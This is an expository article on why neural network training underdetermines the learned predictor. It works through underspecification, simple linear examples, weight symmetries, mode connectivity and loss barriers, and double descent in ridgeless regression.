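# Deep ensembles, double descent and the many minima of neural network loss as evidence that training underdetermines a predictor

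## What does it mean to say that training underdetermines a predictor?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train the network, engineers run it on examples with known answers, measure how wrong its outputs are with a single number, the loss, and nudge every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. They repeat this step thousands of times, a procedure called gradient descent. The result is a predictor, a function that takes an input, such as a photograph of a skin lesion, and returns an output, such as a diagnosis. The predictor is distinct from the weights that encode it, because two very different lists of weights can encode the same function.

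A low loss on the training examples proves little, because a large enough network can memorise them. So engineers also test the predictor on data they kept out of training. Its error on fresh data from the same distribution (the same hospitals, cameras and mix of patients) is called the held-out error, and engineers mostly use it to decide whether a model is good.

The training pipeline is everything the engineers fix before training starts: the data, the network's architecture, the optimiser and its settings, and the rule for accepting a finished model, which is usually that its held-out error is low enough. They leave only the random seed to chance. This number starts the computer's random number generator, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. A run is one execution of the pipeline with one seed. Two runs with different seeds end at different weights, often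 with held-out errors so close that there are no grounds for preferring either model.

In mathematics, a problem is underdetermined when more than one answer satisfies its conditions. The equation a + b = 1 is a simple example. Training a neural network is usually underdetermined too. As DeVore, Hanin and Petrova point out in *Neural Network Approximation* (2020), a network in practice usually has many more weights than training examples, and infinitely many weight settings then generally fit the examples exactly. Something other than the data must determine which of these settings training returns.

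### The definition

Most later work starts from a definition by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020). In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, they call a pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors with equally strong held-out performance. More formally, they consider the near-optimal set, which contains the predictors that the pipeline could return with nearly the lowest held-out error. Which of these the engineers get matters only if they behave differently where the model will be used. In that case, held-out error gives no reason to choose one over another, and the result depends on accidents of training. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, list the seed, the order of the data and even the hardware among these accidents. They describe underspecification as a gap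 between the requirements that practitioners have in mind and those that the pipeline enforces.

D'Amour and colleagues are not quite consistent about what to count. Their introduction counts weight configurations, while their formal definition counts predictors. Counting weight configurations would make almost every network underspecified, so the word would carry very little information. The abstract of the journal version, by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) under the same title, refers to "many distinct predictors", which is the better choice.

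D'Amour and colleagues did not present the basic observation as new. In the introduction to their 2020 paper, they call underspecification a core idea in work on deep ensembles, double descent and loss landscapes. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, each trained from a different seed. Double descent is a pattern in which test error falls as models grow, rises to a peak near the size at which training can just fit every example, and then falls again. The loss landscape is the training loss viewed as a surface over all possible weight settings, with many low points. D'Amour and colleagues complained that researchers had neglected what these ideas imply for deployment, meaning the use of the model on real inputs outside the laboratory. The complaint is fair, but if the earlier work mostly did not look at deployment, it cannot by itself show that models misbehave there.

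Other researchers apply the term to different things. Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Underspecification with Local Ensembles*, apply it to a single prediction. They call a trained model underspecified at an input if many different predictions there are equally consistent with the training data, the architecture and the loss, and they treat "underdetermined" as a synonym. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, apply it to a dataset together with a class of models. They measure the share of the class, by volume, that fits the training and validation data while giving distinct predictions on data from a different distribution. The intended meaning is clear, but taken literally the formula is too strict for yes-or-no classification. It requires every pair of models to disagree almost everywhere, yet among any three such classifiers at least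 two must agree on each input. This definition also leaves out the training algorithm, which in D'Amour and colleagues' definition helps determine which predictors the pipeline can return.

### Two ways to fail in deployment

Underspecification is only one possible reason that a predictor with excellent held-out error can do badly in deployment. D'Amour and colleagues contrast it with an older explanation, structural conflict, in which the predictor with the lowest held-out error must rely on a pattern that fails in deployment. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors mark the skin around lesions that worry them, so ink in a photograph is evidence of a doctor's judgement, which may rest on things the photograph does not show. The predictor with the lowest held-out error therefore has to use the ink. In deployment the ink is missing, because the classifier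 is supposed to help the doctor reach that judgement. All runs then fail alike, so choosing more carefully among those with the lowest held-out error does not help.

Deployment instability occurs when runs of one pipeline have nearly equal held-out error but behave very differently in deployment. Some of these runs may be perfectly good, but nothing in the pipeline distinguishes them from the others. D'Amour and colleagues' main evidence that this happens in practice comes from experiments on medical, image and language models in which they changed little besides the seed.

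### Three claims

Discussions of underspecification slide easily between three claims:

- Many weight settings fit the training data.
- The pipeline returns different functions from run to run.
- Those functions behave differently in deployment.

These claims get stronger down the list, and none implies the next. Suppose a predictor multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the right answer is the input itself. Every pair with ab = 1 fits perfectly, such as 2 and 0.5 or 10 and 0.1, so infinitely many pairs encode the same function. Two runs can also learn different functions without differing in deployment, if they disagree only about inputs that nobody will ever give them.

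If two runs of one architecture respond differently to the same deployment input, they are different functions and must have different weights. But different weights can also compute the same function, so one good experiment on deployment behaviour is better evidence of underdetermination than any amount of evidence about weights.

### Two features and one target

A model with two input features illustrates the mechanism. The right answer is always the value of feature 1, and in the training data feature 2 is an exact copy of feature 1. The model multiplies feature 1 by a weight w₁ and feature 2 by a weight w₂, then adds the results.

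Since the two features are equal in the training data, the model's output on that data is (w₁ + w₂) times feature 1. Every pair of weights that sums to 1 has zero training error. These pairs also have zero held-out error, because the held-out data come from the same distribution and the two features are equal there too.

Which pair does gradient descent reach? If feature 1 has a mean square of 1, the loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². The slope of this loss with respect to w₁ is 2(w₁ + w₂ − 1), and the slope with respect to w₂ is exactly the same. Each step therefore adds the same amount to both weights. Provided that the steps are not too large, the sum converges to 1, while the difference d = w₁ − w₂ never moves from its starting value. The run ends at

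w₁ = (1 + d)/2 and w₂ = (1 − d)/2.

For instance, a run with starting weights of 0.3 and −0.1 has d = 0.4. With a step size of one eighth, the weights move to 0.5 and 0.1, then to 0.6 and 0.2, and approach 0.7 and 0.3.

Suppose someone unplugs the second dial in deployment, so that feature 2 is always zero. The output is then w₁ times feature 1, and the mean squared error is (1 − w₁)², which equals ((1 − d)/2)². A run that started with d = 1 has all its weight on feature 1 and makes no error. A run that started with d = 0 has its weight split evenly and has an error of 0.25. A run that started with d = −1 has all its weight on the copy, so it outputs zero whatever the true reading and has an error of 1. All three runs had zero held-out error. If the second dial had stayed plugged in, they would still have been different functions, but none would have made any error in deployment.

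The average deployment error depends on how the engineers draw the starting weights. If they draw each one from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation s, the average error over many runs is (1 + 2s²)/4, which is 0.255 for s = 0.1 and 0.75 for s = 1. Averaging the predictions of very many runs, as in a deep ensemble, brings the error to 0.25 by removing the variation caused by the starting weights, but the reliance on the copy remains one half.

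Engineers can also remove the randomness by starting every run from zero. Then d = 0, and every run ends with a weight of one half on each feature and a deployment error of 0.25. The pipeline now determines the predictor completely, even though the data leave the choice between the two features as open as before. A comparison of a hundred models trained this way would show no disagreement.

Both outcomes follow from a general result about models that are linear in their weights. DeVore and colleagues show that gradient descent on squared error ends at the fitting solution whose weights have the smallest sum of squares, plus whatever part of the starting weights lies in directions that do not affect the fit. In the example, the smallest solution is one half and one half, and the leftover part is d/2 and −d/2. If the weights start at zero, nothing is left over and gradient descent reaches the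 smallest solution itself, which Hastie and colleagues (2019) state as a well-known fact in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*. This preference for small weights is an inductive bias, meaning anything in a pipeline, other than the data, that favours some fitting predictors over others.

The pipeline that starts from zero can return only one predictor, so it is not underspecified on D'Amour and colleagues' wording. Teney and colleagues' definition ignores the starting weights, so its result is unchanged. Although all runs fail alike, this is not a structural conflict, because a predictor that uses feature 1 alone has zero held-out error and works in deployment. There would be a structural conflict if feature 1 contained some random noise and feature 2 carried the right answer exactly. Then only the weights 0 and 1 would give zero error, and gradient descent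 would find them from any start. If feature 2 were disconnected in deployment, every run would have the same large error. Identical failures across runs therefore do not by themselves show whether the data ruled out every predictor that would have worked in deployment or the pipeline failed to select one.

The two cases therefore need different remedies. In the original example, more data of the same kind would change nothing, but a single training example in which feature 1 is 1 and feature 2 is 0 would force the weights to be 1 and 0. In the noisy version, one such example would have little effect.

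D'Amour and colleagues give a less artificial example, a textbook model of an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the recovery rate, which is one divided by the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this difference and very little else. If the growth rate is 0.1 a day, a transmission rate of 0.3 with 5 infectious days fits the counts, and so does a rate of 0.15 with 20 infectious days. In the standard model, about 6 per cent of the population is infected at once at the peak with the first pair of values, and about 30 per cent with the second. The forecast depends on the value from which the fitting started.

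### The same gap in networks

This arithmetic does not automatically apply to neural networks, because a network's output is not linear in its weights. DeVore and colleagues say that their argument does not carry over directly, although something close to it holds for very wide networks. The two-feature model proves that the claims are logically separate, but how often one holds without the other in practice is an empirical question.

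There is at least good evidence that networks can resemble the pipeline that starts from zero, in which the data allow more than one predictor but training reaches the same one each time. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which several features each predict the label on their own. In one dataset, every image had a handwritten digit on top and a photograph below, with zeros always paired with cars and ones with trucks. They trained four standard image networks, then shuffled either the digits or the photographs across images so that the shuffled part no longer matched the label. The networks' accuracy stayed the same when the photographs were shuffled but fell to chance when the digits were. Yet one of the four architectures reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

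The gap between 95.4 and 100 per cent means that the two halves were not quite equally good. But Shah and colleagues found the same thing on synthetic data where the harder features were perfectly predictive, and where networks reached full accuracy on them after the experimenters removed the easy feature. Averaging several independently trained networks produced an ensemble that still ignored the harder features. Teney and colleagues report a similar result for images made of four tiles, any one of which predicts the label. Ordinary training produced a model that used a few pixels of the digit tile. They note that different initial weights do not always produce significantly different models, and they had to penalise similarity between models to get ones that used the other tiles.

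These are constructed datasets, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the pattern holds more widely. The preference for simple features is also not fixed. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as data compression, in which a more complicated rule is preferred only if it shortens the description of the labels by more than the rule's own extra length. The theory predicts that learners move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the training set grows, and networks did so as predicted on a partly synthetic benchmark. On this account, more data can move a learner to the complex feature only if that feature predicts the labels better. In the two-feature example, both features predict the labels equally well, so more data would not change the learner's preference for the simple one.

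This limits what comparing seeds can establish. Disagreement between runs shows that the pipeline did not fully determine the predictor, but agreement may come from either the data or the inductive bias. D'Amour and colleagues accept this point. They treat variation between runs as a sign of underspecification rather than as underspecification itself, and they warn that tests which vary only the seed will underestimate it.

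## How many of a network's minima are different predictors?

A minimum is a weight setting from which no small change lowers the training loss. Neural networks have an enormous number of minima, many of which encode exactly the same function as others.

### Copies of one function

A hidden unit is one step in a network's calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. The units in the next layer then multiply its output by weights of their own. (Biases count as weights from here on.)

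The order of the units within a layer doesn't affect the function the network computes. Swapping two units along with all their weights only changes the order in which the next layer adds up the same numbers.

Some activation functions allow further copies. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the sign of every weight into a tanh unit reverses the sign of its output. Reversing the sign of every weight out of the unit then cancels the change. In a network with one hidden layer of 10 tanh units, there are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to order the units and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to choose which ones to flip, so about 3.7 billion weight settings give the same function. This count assumes that every unit responds to the input and affects the output, and that no two units compute the same function or its negative.

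A network with ten units is tiny. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) estimates that ResNet-50, a standard image network, has about 10 to the power of 55,109 reorderings of its units, compared with an estimated 10 to the power of 82 atoms in the observable universe.

With the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for negative sums and leaves positive sums unchanged, the copies form continuous curves. Multiplying all the weights into a ReLU unit by a positive number α multiplies its output by α, and dividing the weights out of the unit by α restores the original function. Since α can be any positive number, every ReLU unit in use adds a direction in which the weights can move forever without changing any prediction. The pairs with ab = 1 in the earlier multiplication example behave the same way.

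Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have larger families of copies. Their attention heads score how relevant each piece of the input is to every other piece by comparing two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes two symmetries: the heads in a layer can come in any order, and multiplying a head's query weights by any invertible matrix has no effect if its key weights are multiplied by the inverse transpose. For a head with 64 channels, that matrix has 4,096 entries that can vary freely, although some ways of encoding word positions restrict the choice.

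### More weights than data points

Besides symmetry, having more weights than training examples can also give a network many minima. In *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, Cooper (2018) considers a network with n weights and a single output, trained on d examples with squared error. Fitting one example exactly imposes one equation on the weights. Each equation normally removes one dimension from the space of possible settings, so if n is larger than d, the settings that fit every example should form a surface with n − d dimensions.

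Cooper proves this for smooth activation functions, though the training labels may first need an arbitrarily small change, and the surface may be empty. For one family of activation functions, Cooper also shows that the surface is not empty if the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples. At a typical point on the surface, the loss curves upwards in d directions and is flat, to second order, in the other n − d. The two-feature model is a small example of this, since its data impose one condition on two weights and leave a line of solutions.

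If the network has several outputs, each example imposes one equation per output. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so it imposes 500,000 equations. By this count, a version of the image network VGG-16 with 14.7 million weights would have about 14.2 million dimensions left over. ResNet-20, an ordinary network for this dataset, has only about 274,000 weights and would have none.

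These figures are only a rough guide, because image classifiers usually break the theorem's assumptions. Most use ReLU, which has a corner at zero. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) notes that these corners divide the loss into smooth regions with non-smooth boundaries, and that the zero-loss set can contain singular points where it is not a proper surface. Classifiers also usually minimise cross-entropy, a loss that penalises low probability on the right label and never reaches zero at finite weights.

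The points on such a surface do not necessarily encode different functions. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) analyses a setting in which the data cover every possible input, so only one function has zero loss. In its experiment, a "teacher" network with 4 hidden units generated the labels for 50 "student" networks with 10 hidden units each. All 50 students reached essentially zero loss, and each of their 500 hidden units was either a copy of a teacher unit or part of a group whose contributions cancelled out. Because the students had spare units, the zero-loss solutions still formed a continuous surface, and every point on it encoded the teacher's function.

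The answer changes with finite data, where infinitely many different predictors can reach zero loss. Suppose the network with 10 tanh units has one input and one output. It then has 31 weights, and with 10 training examples to fit, its zero-loss surface generically has 21 dimensions. If no unit is redundant, the only other weights that encode the same function come from reordering the units or flipping their signs, so each function occupies 3.7 billion isolated points. The 21-dimensional surface must therefore contain infinitely many functions, which agree on the 10 examples but differ at some other inputs.

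That conclusion is stronger than the first of the three claims, that many weight settings fit the data, but weaker than the second, that the pipeline returns different functions from run to run. *Don't Stop Me Yet* (2026), which proposes a method for sampling points on these surfaces, says only that the points "may" give different predictions on unseen inputs. The caution is right, because a dimension count does not show how much the functions differ or which of them training can reach. In the two-feature model, runs that start from zero always reach the same function.

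### Low-loss paths between trained networks

Researchers used to picture minima as the bottoms of separate valleys. The loss usually rises steeply along a straight line between the weights of two separately trained networks. In 2018, two groups independently found that curved paths avoid this rise.

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, looked for a path of two straight segments connecting two trained networks. They kept the endpoints fixed and trained the weights at the bend, adjusting them at each step to lower the loss at a random point on the path. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, test error on the straight line between the networks reached 90 per cent, the same as random guessing among ten classes. On the bent path it never exceeded 7.3 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent at the ends. The worst result was for a wide residual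 network, where error rose from 4.5 to 10.4 per cent along the bent path, although a smooth curve between the same endpoints stayed below 5 per cent.

*Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, by Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), uses a method from chemistry for finding the easiest route between two arrangements of a molecule. The method starts with a chain of points on the straight line between two minima. Gradient descent moves each point sideways, towards lower loss, and the method adds points wherever the loss between neighbours is still too high. For a 40-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-10, the average training loss was 0.0008 at the minima and 0.0046 at the highest points of the paths, which is nearly six times as high but far below the loss of an untrained network, about 2.3. Test error rose from 5.6 to 6.0 per cent.

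*Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton, Maddox and colleagues, 2021) extended the finding from paths to multi-dimensional regions of low loss that contain many independently trained networks.

Draxler and colleagues explain how spare capacity can open a path between minima, using a network that computes whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Two hidden units are enough for this, and swapping them gives a second minimum with the same function. With only two units, no continuous path between these minima classifies all four possible inputs correctly throughout. Adding a third hidden unit makes such a path possible. The spare unit replaces the second, the second changes into a copy of the first while it has no effect on the output, and the first then replaces the spare.

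This path joins two copies of one function, so a low-loss path is not evidence that its endpoints are different functions. The absence of a path is not evidence of this either. The solutions of ab = 1 form two separate branches, one with both numbers positive and one with both negative. Any route between them passes through a setting that outputs zero, yet both branches encode the same function. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that the minima of larger networks without activation functions can similarly fall into disconnected pieces that become connected once the hidden units are reordered.

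### Barriers on the straight line

Since curved paths seem to connect almost everything, later work mostly returned to straight lines, which separate networks more sharply. If θ_A and θ_B are two weight settings and L is the loss, the barrier between them is

B(θ_A, θ_B) = max over λ from 0 to 1 of { L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − [(1 − λ)L(θ_A) + λL(θ_B)] }.

The first term is the loss of the network a fraction λ of the way along the line. The bracket is the loss that network would have if loss changed linearly between the endpoints, so the barrier is the largest amount by which the actual loss exceeds this value. Some papers instead subtract the mean of the two endpoint losses, which gives the same barrier when those losses are equal. Two networks with a barrier near zero are linearly connected and lie in the same basin.

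In the toy models, the barrier between two solutions is a poor guide to whether they are different functions. The settings (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both encode multiplication by 1, but their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), multiplies by about 1.56, so for inputs with a mean square of 1 the barrier is 0.5625² ≈ 0.32. In the two-feature model, every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits perfectly, so the barrier between any two solutions is zero. Yet these solutions are all different functions, and their deployment errors range from zero upwards once the second feature fails.

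Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used barriers to find out how early in training a network's final basin is determined. They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different random order of images and different random alterations to them. They measured barriers in classification error and ignored any below two percentage points.

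When the copies separated at the very start, error on the line between the finished networks rose to the level of guessing, even though both had begun from identical weights. The only exception was a small network for recognising handwritten digits. This rise in error disappeared when the copies separated later, after 3 per cent of training for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and after 20 per cent for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. For the two CIFAR-10 networks tested, giving the copies a full-length training run after the split made no difference, so the result was not just due to their having less time to drift apart. Two ResNet-20 copies that separated after 3 per cent of training still ended up more than half as far apart as the distance a network travels in the whole of training.

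Starting from an already trained network has a similar effect. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on a new task, using chest X-rays or various kinds of pictures. Two fine-tuning runs from the same trained weights generally had no barrier between them. Two runs from random weights had a clear barrier, which was only slightly smaller when both runs started from the same random weights.

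*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) finds that fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained language model can each end in one of a few basins, and that models in different basins seem to generalise differently.

### Reordering the units

If the order of the units is arbitrary, some barriers may exist only because two networks have similar units in different places. In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that this explains nearly all barriers. As *REPAIR* (2022) states the conjecture, if two networks are wide enough and trained by ordinary gradient methods, a suitable reordering of their units will, with high probability, leave almost no barrier between them.

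Ainsworth and colleagues tested the idea by searching for good reorderings. Their fastest method reorders the units of network B so that B's weights match network A's as closely as possible. Finding the best order for all layers at once is computationally intractable in general, so the method improves one layer at a time and repeats until nothing changes, which usually takes seconds or minutes. Reordering removed the barrier between two independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, apparently for the first time. On ImageNet it lowered the barrier but did not remove it, and they suggested that wider networks might eliminate the rest.

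They also constructed by hand a pair of solutions that no reordering can connect. This does not refute the conjecture, which covers only solutions that training typically finds. But it shows that the shape of the loss surface cannot be the whole explanation, and that training must favour solutions that line up with each other.

In the conjecture's formal version, the reordering of a network depends only on that network, and the reordered network must connect to every other typical solution without reordering that solution. Any two typical solutions would then both connect to the same third network, so a path with one bend would join them without reordering either one. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out this consequence and distinguishes the claim from a weaker one, in which the reordering may depend on the pair. Aligning two networks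 at a time tests only the weaker claim.

The separate basins of the fine-tuned language models are harder to attribute to the ordering of units. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* applied Ainsworth and colleagues' reordering method within each attention head, and the method left the units in their original order. The basins therefore probably stay separate under reordering, though a better search might find an order that joins them.

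Transformers trained from scratch have other symmetries besides reordering. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) also allows a rotation of the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports the loss barriers that remain after a similar alignment, for small language models trained on about 983 million tokens (words or parts of words). With AdamW, a standard optimiser, the straight-line barrier was still between 0.26 and 0.45. In the usual units, a rise of that size means that the model gives the correct next token 23 to 36 per cent less probability, on a geometric average. A bent path lowered the barrier considerably. The paper also gives a mathematical example in which the zero-loss set of a narrow network splits into separate pieces and different optimisers end up in different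 ones, so more alignment would not always help.

Even if the conjecture were true of every network in use, different runs could still return different predictors, which the phrase "a single basin" makes easy to miss. Reordering doesn't change a network's function. If networks A and B gave different answers on 500 photographs before the alignment, they give different answers on the same 500 afterwards, even if the barrier has fallen to zero.

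### Whether predictions change along the way

If the two ends of a path are different functions, the function must change somewhere between them. Draxler and colleagues checked whether the ends differed by comparing their errors, and found that no two minima among their residual and dense networks shared more than 70 per cent of their misclassified test images.

Garipov and colleagues tested how far along the path the network becomes a different function. Averaging the outputs of two identical functions cannot reduce the error, so a reduction shows that the functions differ. For a ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, they averaged the network at one end of the path with a network further along. The error began to fall when the second network was about a tenth of the way along, and from about four tenths onwards the pair did as well as the two endpoints averaged together. An average of 50 networks spread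 along the whole path had an error of 21.03 per cent, compared with 22.0 per cent for the two endpoints and 21.01 per cent for three independently trained networks.

This test was necessary because a path can keep accuracy steady without changing any predicted label. Garipov and colleagues describe one for ReLU networks without batch normalisation, a common rescaling step. Shrinking all the weights towards zero, with the biases shrinking at matching rates, reduces every class's score by the same factor, so the highest-scoring class stays the same. Two networks can be connected by shrinking both until they meet at zero, and each keeps its accuracy except at zero. But the training loss rises a great deal along this path, unlike the paths they found by training.

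Networks can also disagree substantially when no loss barrier separates them. Garipov and colleagues collected several networks from one run by repeatedly raising and lowering the step size near the end of training. Loss and error stayed low on the straight lines between successive networks. Two networks from the same run still gave different labels to 14.57 per cent of the CIFAR-100 test images, about a quarter less than the 19.97 per cent for two networks from independent runs.

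Neyshabur and colleagues also found no barrier between two networks that made different predictions. Both were fine-tuned on clip art from the same checkpoint, but on 1,203 test images one was right and the other wrong, compared with 1,631 for two networks trained from random weights. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned networks make similar mistakes, but the fine-tuned pair also made far fewer mistakes. About 16 per cent of each fine-tuned network's errors were ones its partner avoided, compared with about 13 per cent for the networks trained from random weights. On clip art, at least, the fine-tuned networks seem to disagree less because they are more accurate, not because their errors match more closely.

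They also fine-tuned the same checkpoint separately on photographs, clip art and rough drawings. Accuracy on a given kind of picture rose in the middle of the line between two of these networks' weights, and they concluded that all the networks shared one basin. If so, one basin can contain different predictors, since a network trained on photographs is a different predictor from one trained on drawings.

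Frankle and colleagues made the most direct comparison by counting the test images on which their two copies disagreed. In ordinary networks, they saw no relationship between this count and the barrier. The count was generally about the same whether the copies had separated early and ended in different basins or separated later and ended in the same one. They did see a relationship in networks from which they had removed most of the weights. For ResNet-20, disagreements fell from about 1,100 to about 350 out of 10,000 images when the barrier disappeared, and higher accuracy explains only part of the fall. So barriers are sometimes related to differences between predictors, but nobody can tell from the loss surface how large those differences are.

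The geometry of the loss surface by itself establishes only the first of the three claims. Combined with a count of the symmetries, it can also prove that some of the functions that fit the data differ from one another, but not that training ever returns more than one of them. To show that it does, we have to compare the answers that networks from separate runs give to the same inputs, as these experiments did with test images. Most of those images came from the same source as the training data, so the comparisons support the second claim but provide almost no evidence about the third, which concerns behaviour in deployment.

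## What does double descent show about choosing among many perfect fits?

A large network can fit its training data perfectly in infinitely many ways, so its error on new data depends on which fit it learns. Double descent is the best-known evidence about how training selects among these fits.

Statistics textbooks long taught that as a model grows, its error on fresh data falls and then rises, in a U shape. On this view, a model with too few adjustable weights misses the pattern in the data, while one with too many also fits accidents of the training examples, such as wrong labels. Yet neural networks with zero training error often do well on fresh data. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) puts both observations on one curve. After the bottom of the U, error rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, the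 size at which training can just fit every example, and then falls again, typically to below the bottom of the U.

Their clearest experiment used 10,000 images of handwritten digits and a network whose first layer was random and fixed, so training adjusted only the output weights. With 10,000 random features, one per image, the model was just large enough to fit the training data, and its classifications of new digits were useless. Error dropped steeply as they added more features, and a version with infinitely many did best. An ordinary network with one hidden layer gave a similar curve on 4,000 digits. With ten outputs per image, it had 40,000 values to fit, and it became large enough to fit them at about 40,000 weights, or 50 hidden units.

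Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces the double descent curve back at least to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989, before it had that name. Belkin and colleagues suggest why so few people noticed it. Statisticians mostly worked with a small, fixed set of features or penalised complicated fits, which flattens the peak. People who trained networks usually ended training when test error stopped improving, which hides the peak. The peak is also narrow, so anyone who tries only a few model sizes can miss it.

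According to *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019), Nakkiran and colleagues demonstrated double descent in modern deep networks in 2019. They argued that test error peaks when the number of training examples is about equal to the largest number the training procedure can fit. Longer training raises the number it can fit, so test error can also peak partway through a single run. It can also peak as the dataset grows to about the size the procedure can fit. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes a typical experiment, which trains ResNet18 image networks on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 passes through the data, with 15 per cent of the training labels deliberately made wrong.

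*On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports that Nakkiran and colleagues found double descent most prominent when they added wrong labels. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) likewise reports that wrong labels raise the peak and move it towards larger models, and concludes that a peak at the threshold is not universal in deep learning.

### Why the peak comes at the threshold

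Linear regression shows the mechanism exactly. Suppose there are n training examples, each with p independent features that have mean 0 and variance 1. The label is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise with variance s². The squares of the true weights add up to r², and g = p/n is the number of weights per training example.

When there are fewer weights (p) than examples (n), noise in the labels generally rules out a perfect fit, and least squares finds the closest fit. When p equals n, exactly one perfect fit exists, and it must reproduce the noise in every label, even if that requires very large weights. When p is larger than n, there are infinitely many perfect fits.

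The smallest possible case has one training example and one feature, whose value in that example happens to be 0.1. If the label contains noise e, an exact fit shifts the weight by 10e. On new inputs, where the feature has a mean square of 1, this shift adds 100e² to the mean squared error. If the model also has a second feature, with the value 1 in the training example, any pair of weights with 0.1w₁ + w₂ equal to the label fits exactly. In the pair with the smallest sum of squares, the noise shifts the weights by only 0.099e and 0.99e, which adds 0.99e² to the error.

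In the smallest fit, the second feature also accounts for nearly all of the signal. If the true weights are 1 and 0, the noise-free label is 0.1, but the fitted weights are about 0.01 and 0.1.

With many features and nearly as many examples, some combination of features almost always varies very little across the training set, like the feature with the value 0.1. That is why the noise does so much damage near the threshold. Beyond it, gradient descent from zero weights reaches the smallest perfect fit, as in the two-feature example. For this fit, *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* gives the error when n and p are both large:

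- for g below 1, s²g/(1 − g)
- for g above 1, r²(1 − 1/g) + s²/(g − 1)

This is the mean squared distance from the noise-free answer, so it leaves out the noise in the new labels themselves.

Both formulas are easy to check. Above the threshold, the smallest fit is a combination of the n training inputs, which span only n of the p dimensions. The features favour no direction, so on average this span contains a share n/p = 1/g of the true weights' squared length, and the fit misses the remaining r²(1 − 1/g). For random matrices with normally distributed entries, a standard result gives the average error from noise as s²p/(n − p − 1) below the threshold and s²n/(p − n − 1) above it. These are the same expression with n and p exchanged, and for large n and p they approach the noise terms in the formulas.

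The table shows the errors for r² = 4 and s² = 1.

| Weights per example (g) | Error from missed signal | Error from noise | Total error | Total error with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1.40 |
| 1.1 | 0.36 | 10 | 10.36 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.56 |

Near the threshold, the fitted model does much worse than a model that always predicts zero, which has an error of 4. After the peak, error is lowest at g = r/(r − s), which is 2 here. It then rises back towards 4 because the fit misses more and more of the signal.

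In this model, the error in the second descent never falls below its lowest point in the first. The largest models can do best, as in Belkin and colleagues' experiments, only if the extra features carry useful information. Hastie and colleagues show this with a model in which many noisy features all reflect a few hidden variables. Each new feature adds a little information about those variables, so the error can keep falling no matter how many features there already are.

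The formulas also show how more data can hurt, the subject of *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*. With 1,000 features and 500 examples, g is 2 and the error is 3. With 909 examples, g falls to 1.1 and the error rises to 10.4. The error comes down only with still more data, reaching 1 at 2,000 examples.

The last column of the table is for ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights and so no longer fits the data perfectly. Hastie and colleagues show that, in this setting, the best penalty gives a lower error than the smallest perfect fit at every value of g. The best λ is s²g/r², and the error is then s²gm, where m is the positive solution of gλm² + (1 − g + λ)m = 1. This error rises steadily with g, without a peak. The peak in the unpenalized case therefore comes from requiring a perfect fit, rather than simply from having as many weights as examples.

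### One predictor for each dataset

This linear model shows double descent even though all runs that start from zero on the same training set reach the same predictor, the only smallest perfect fit. The noise term, which statisticians call "variance", measures how much the predictor would change if the same inputs came with different noise in their labels, not how much it would change with a different seed. A double descent curve is therefore no evidence for the second of the three claims, that the pipeline returns different functions from run to run.

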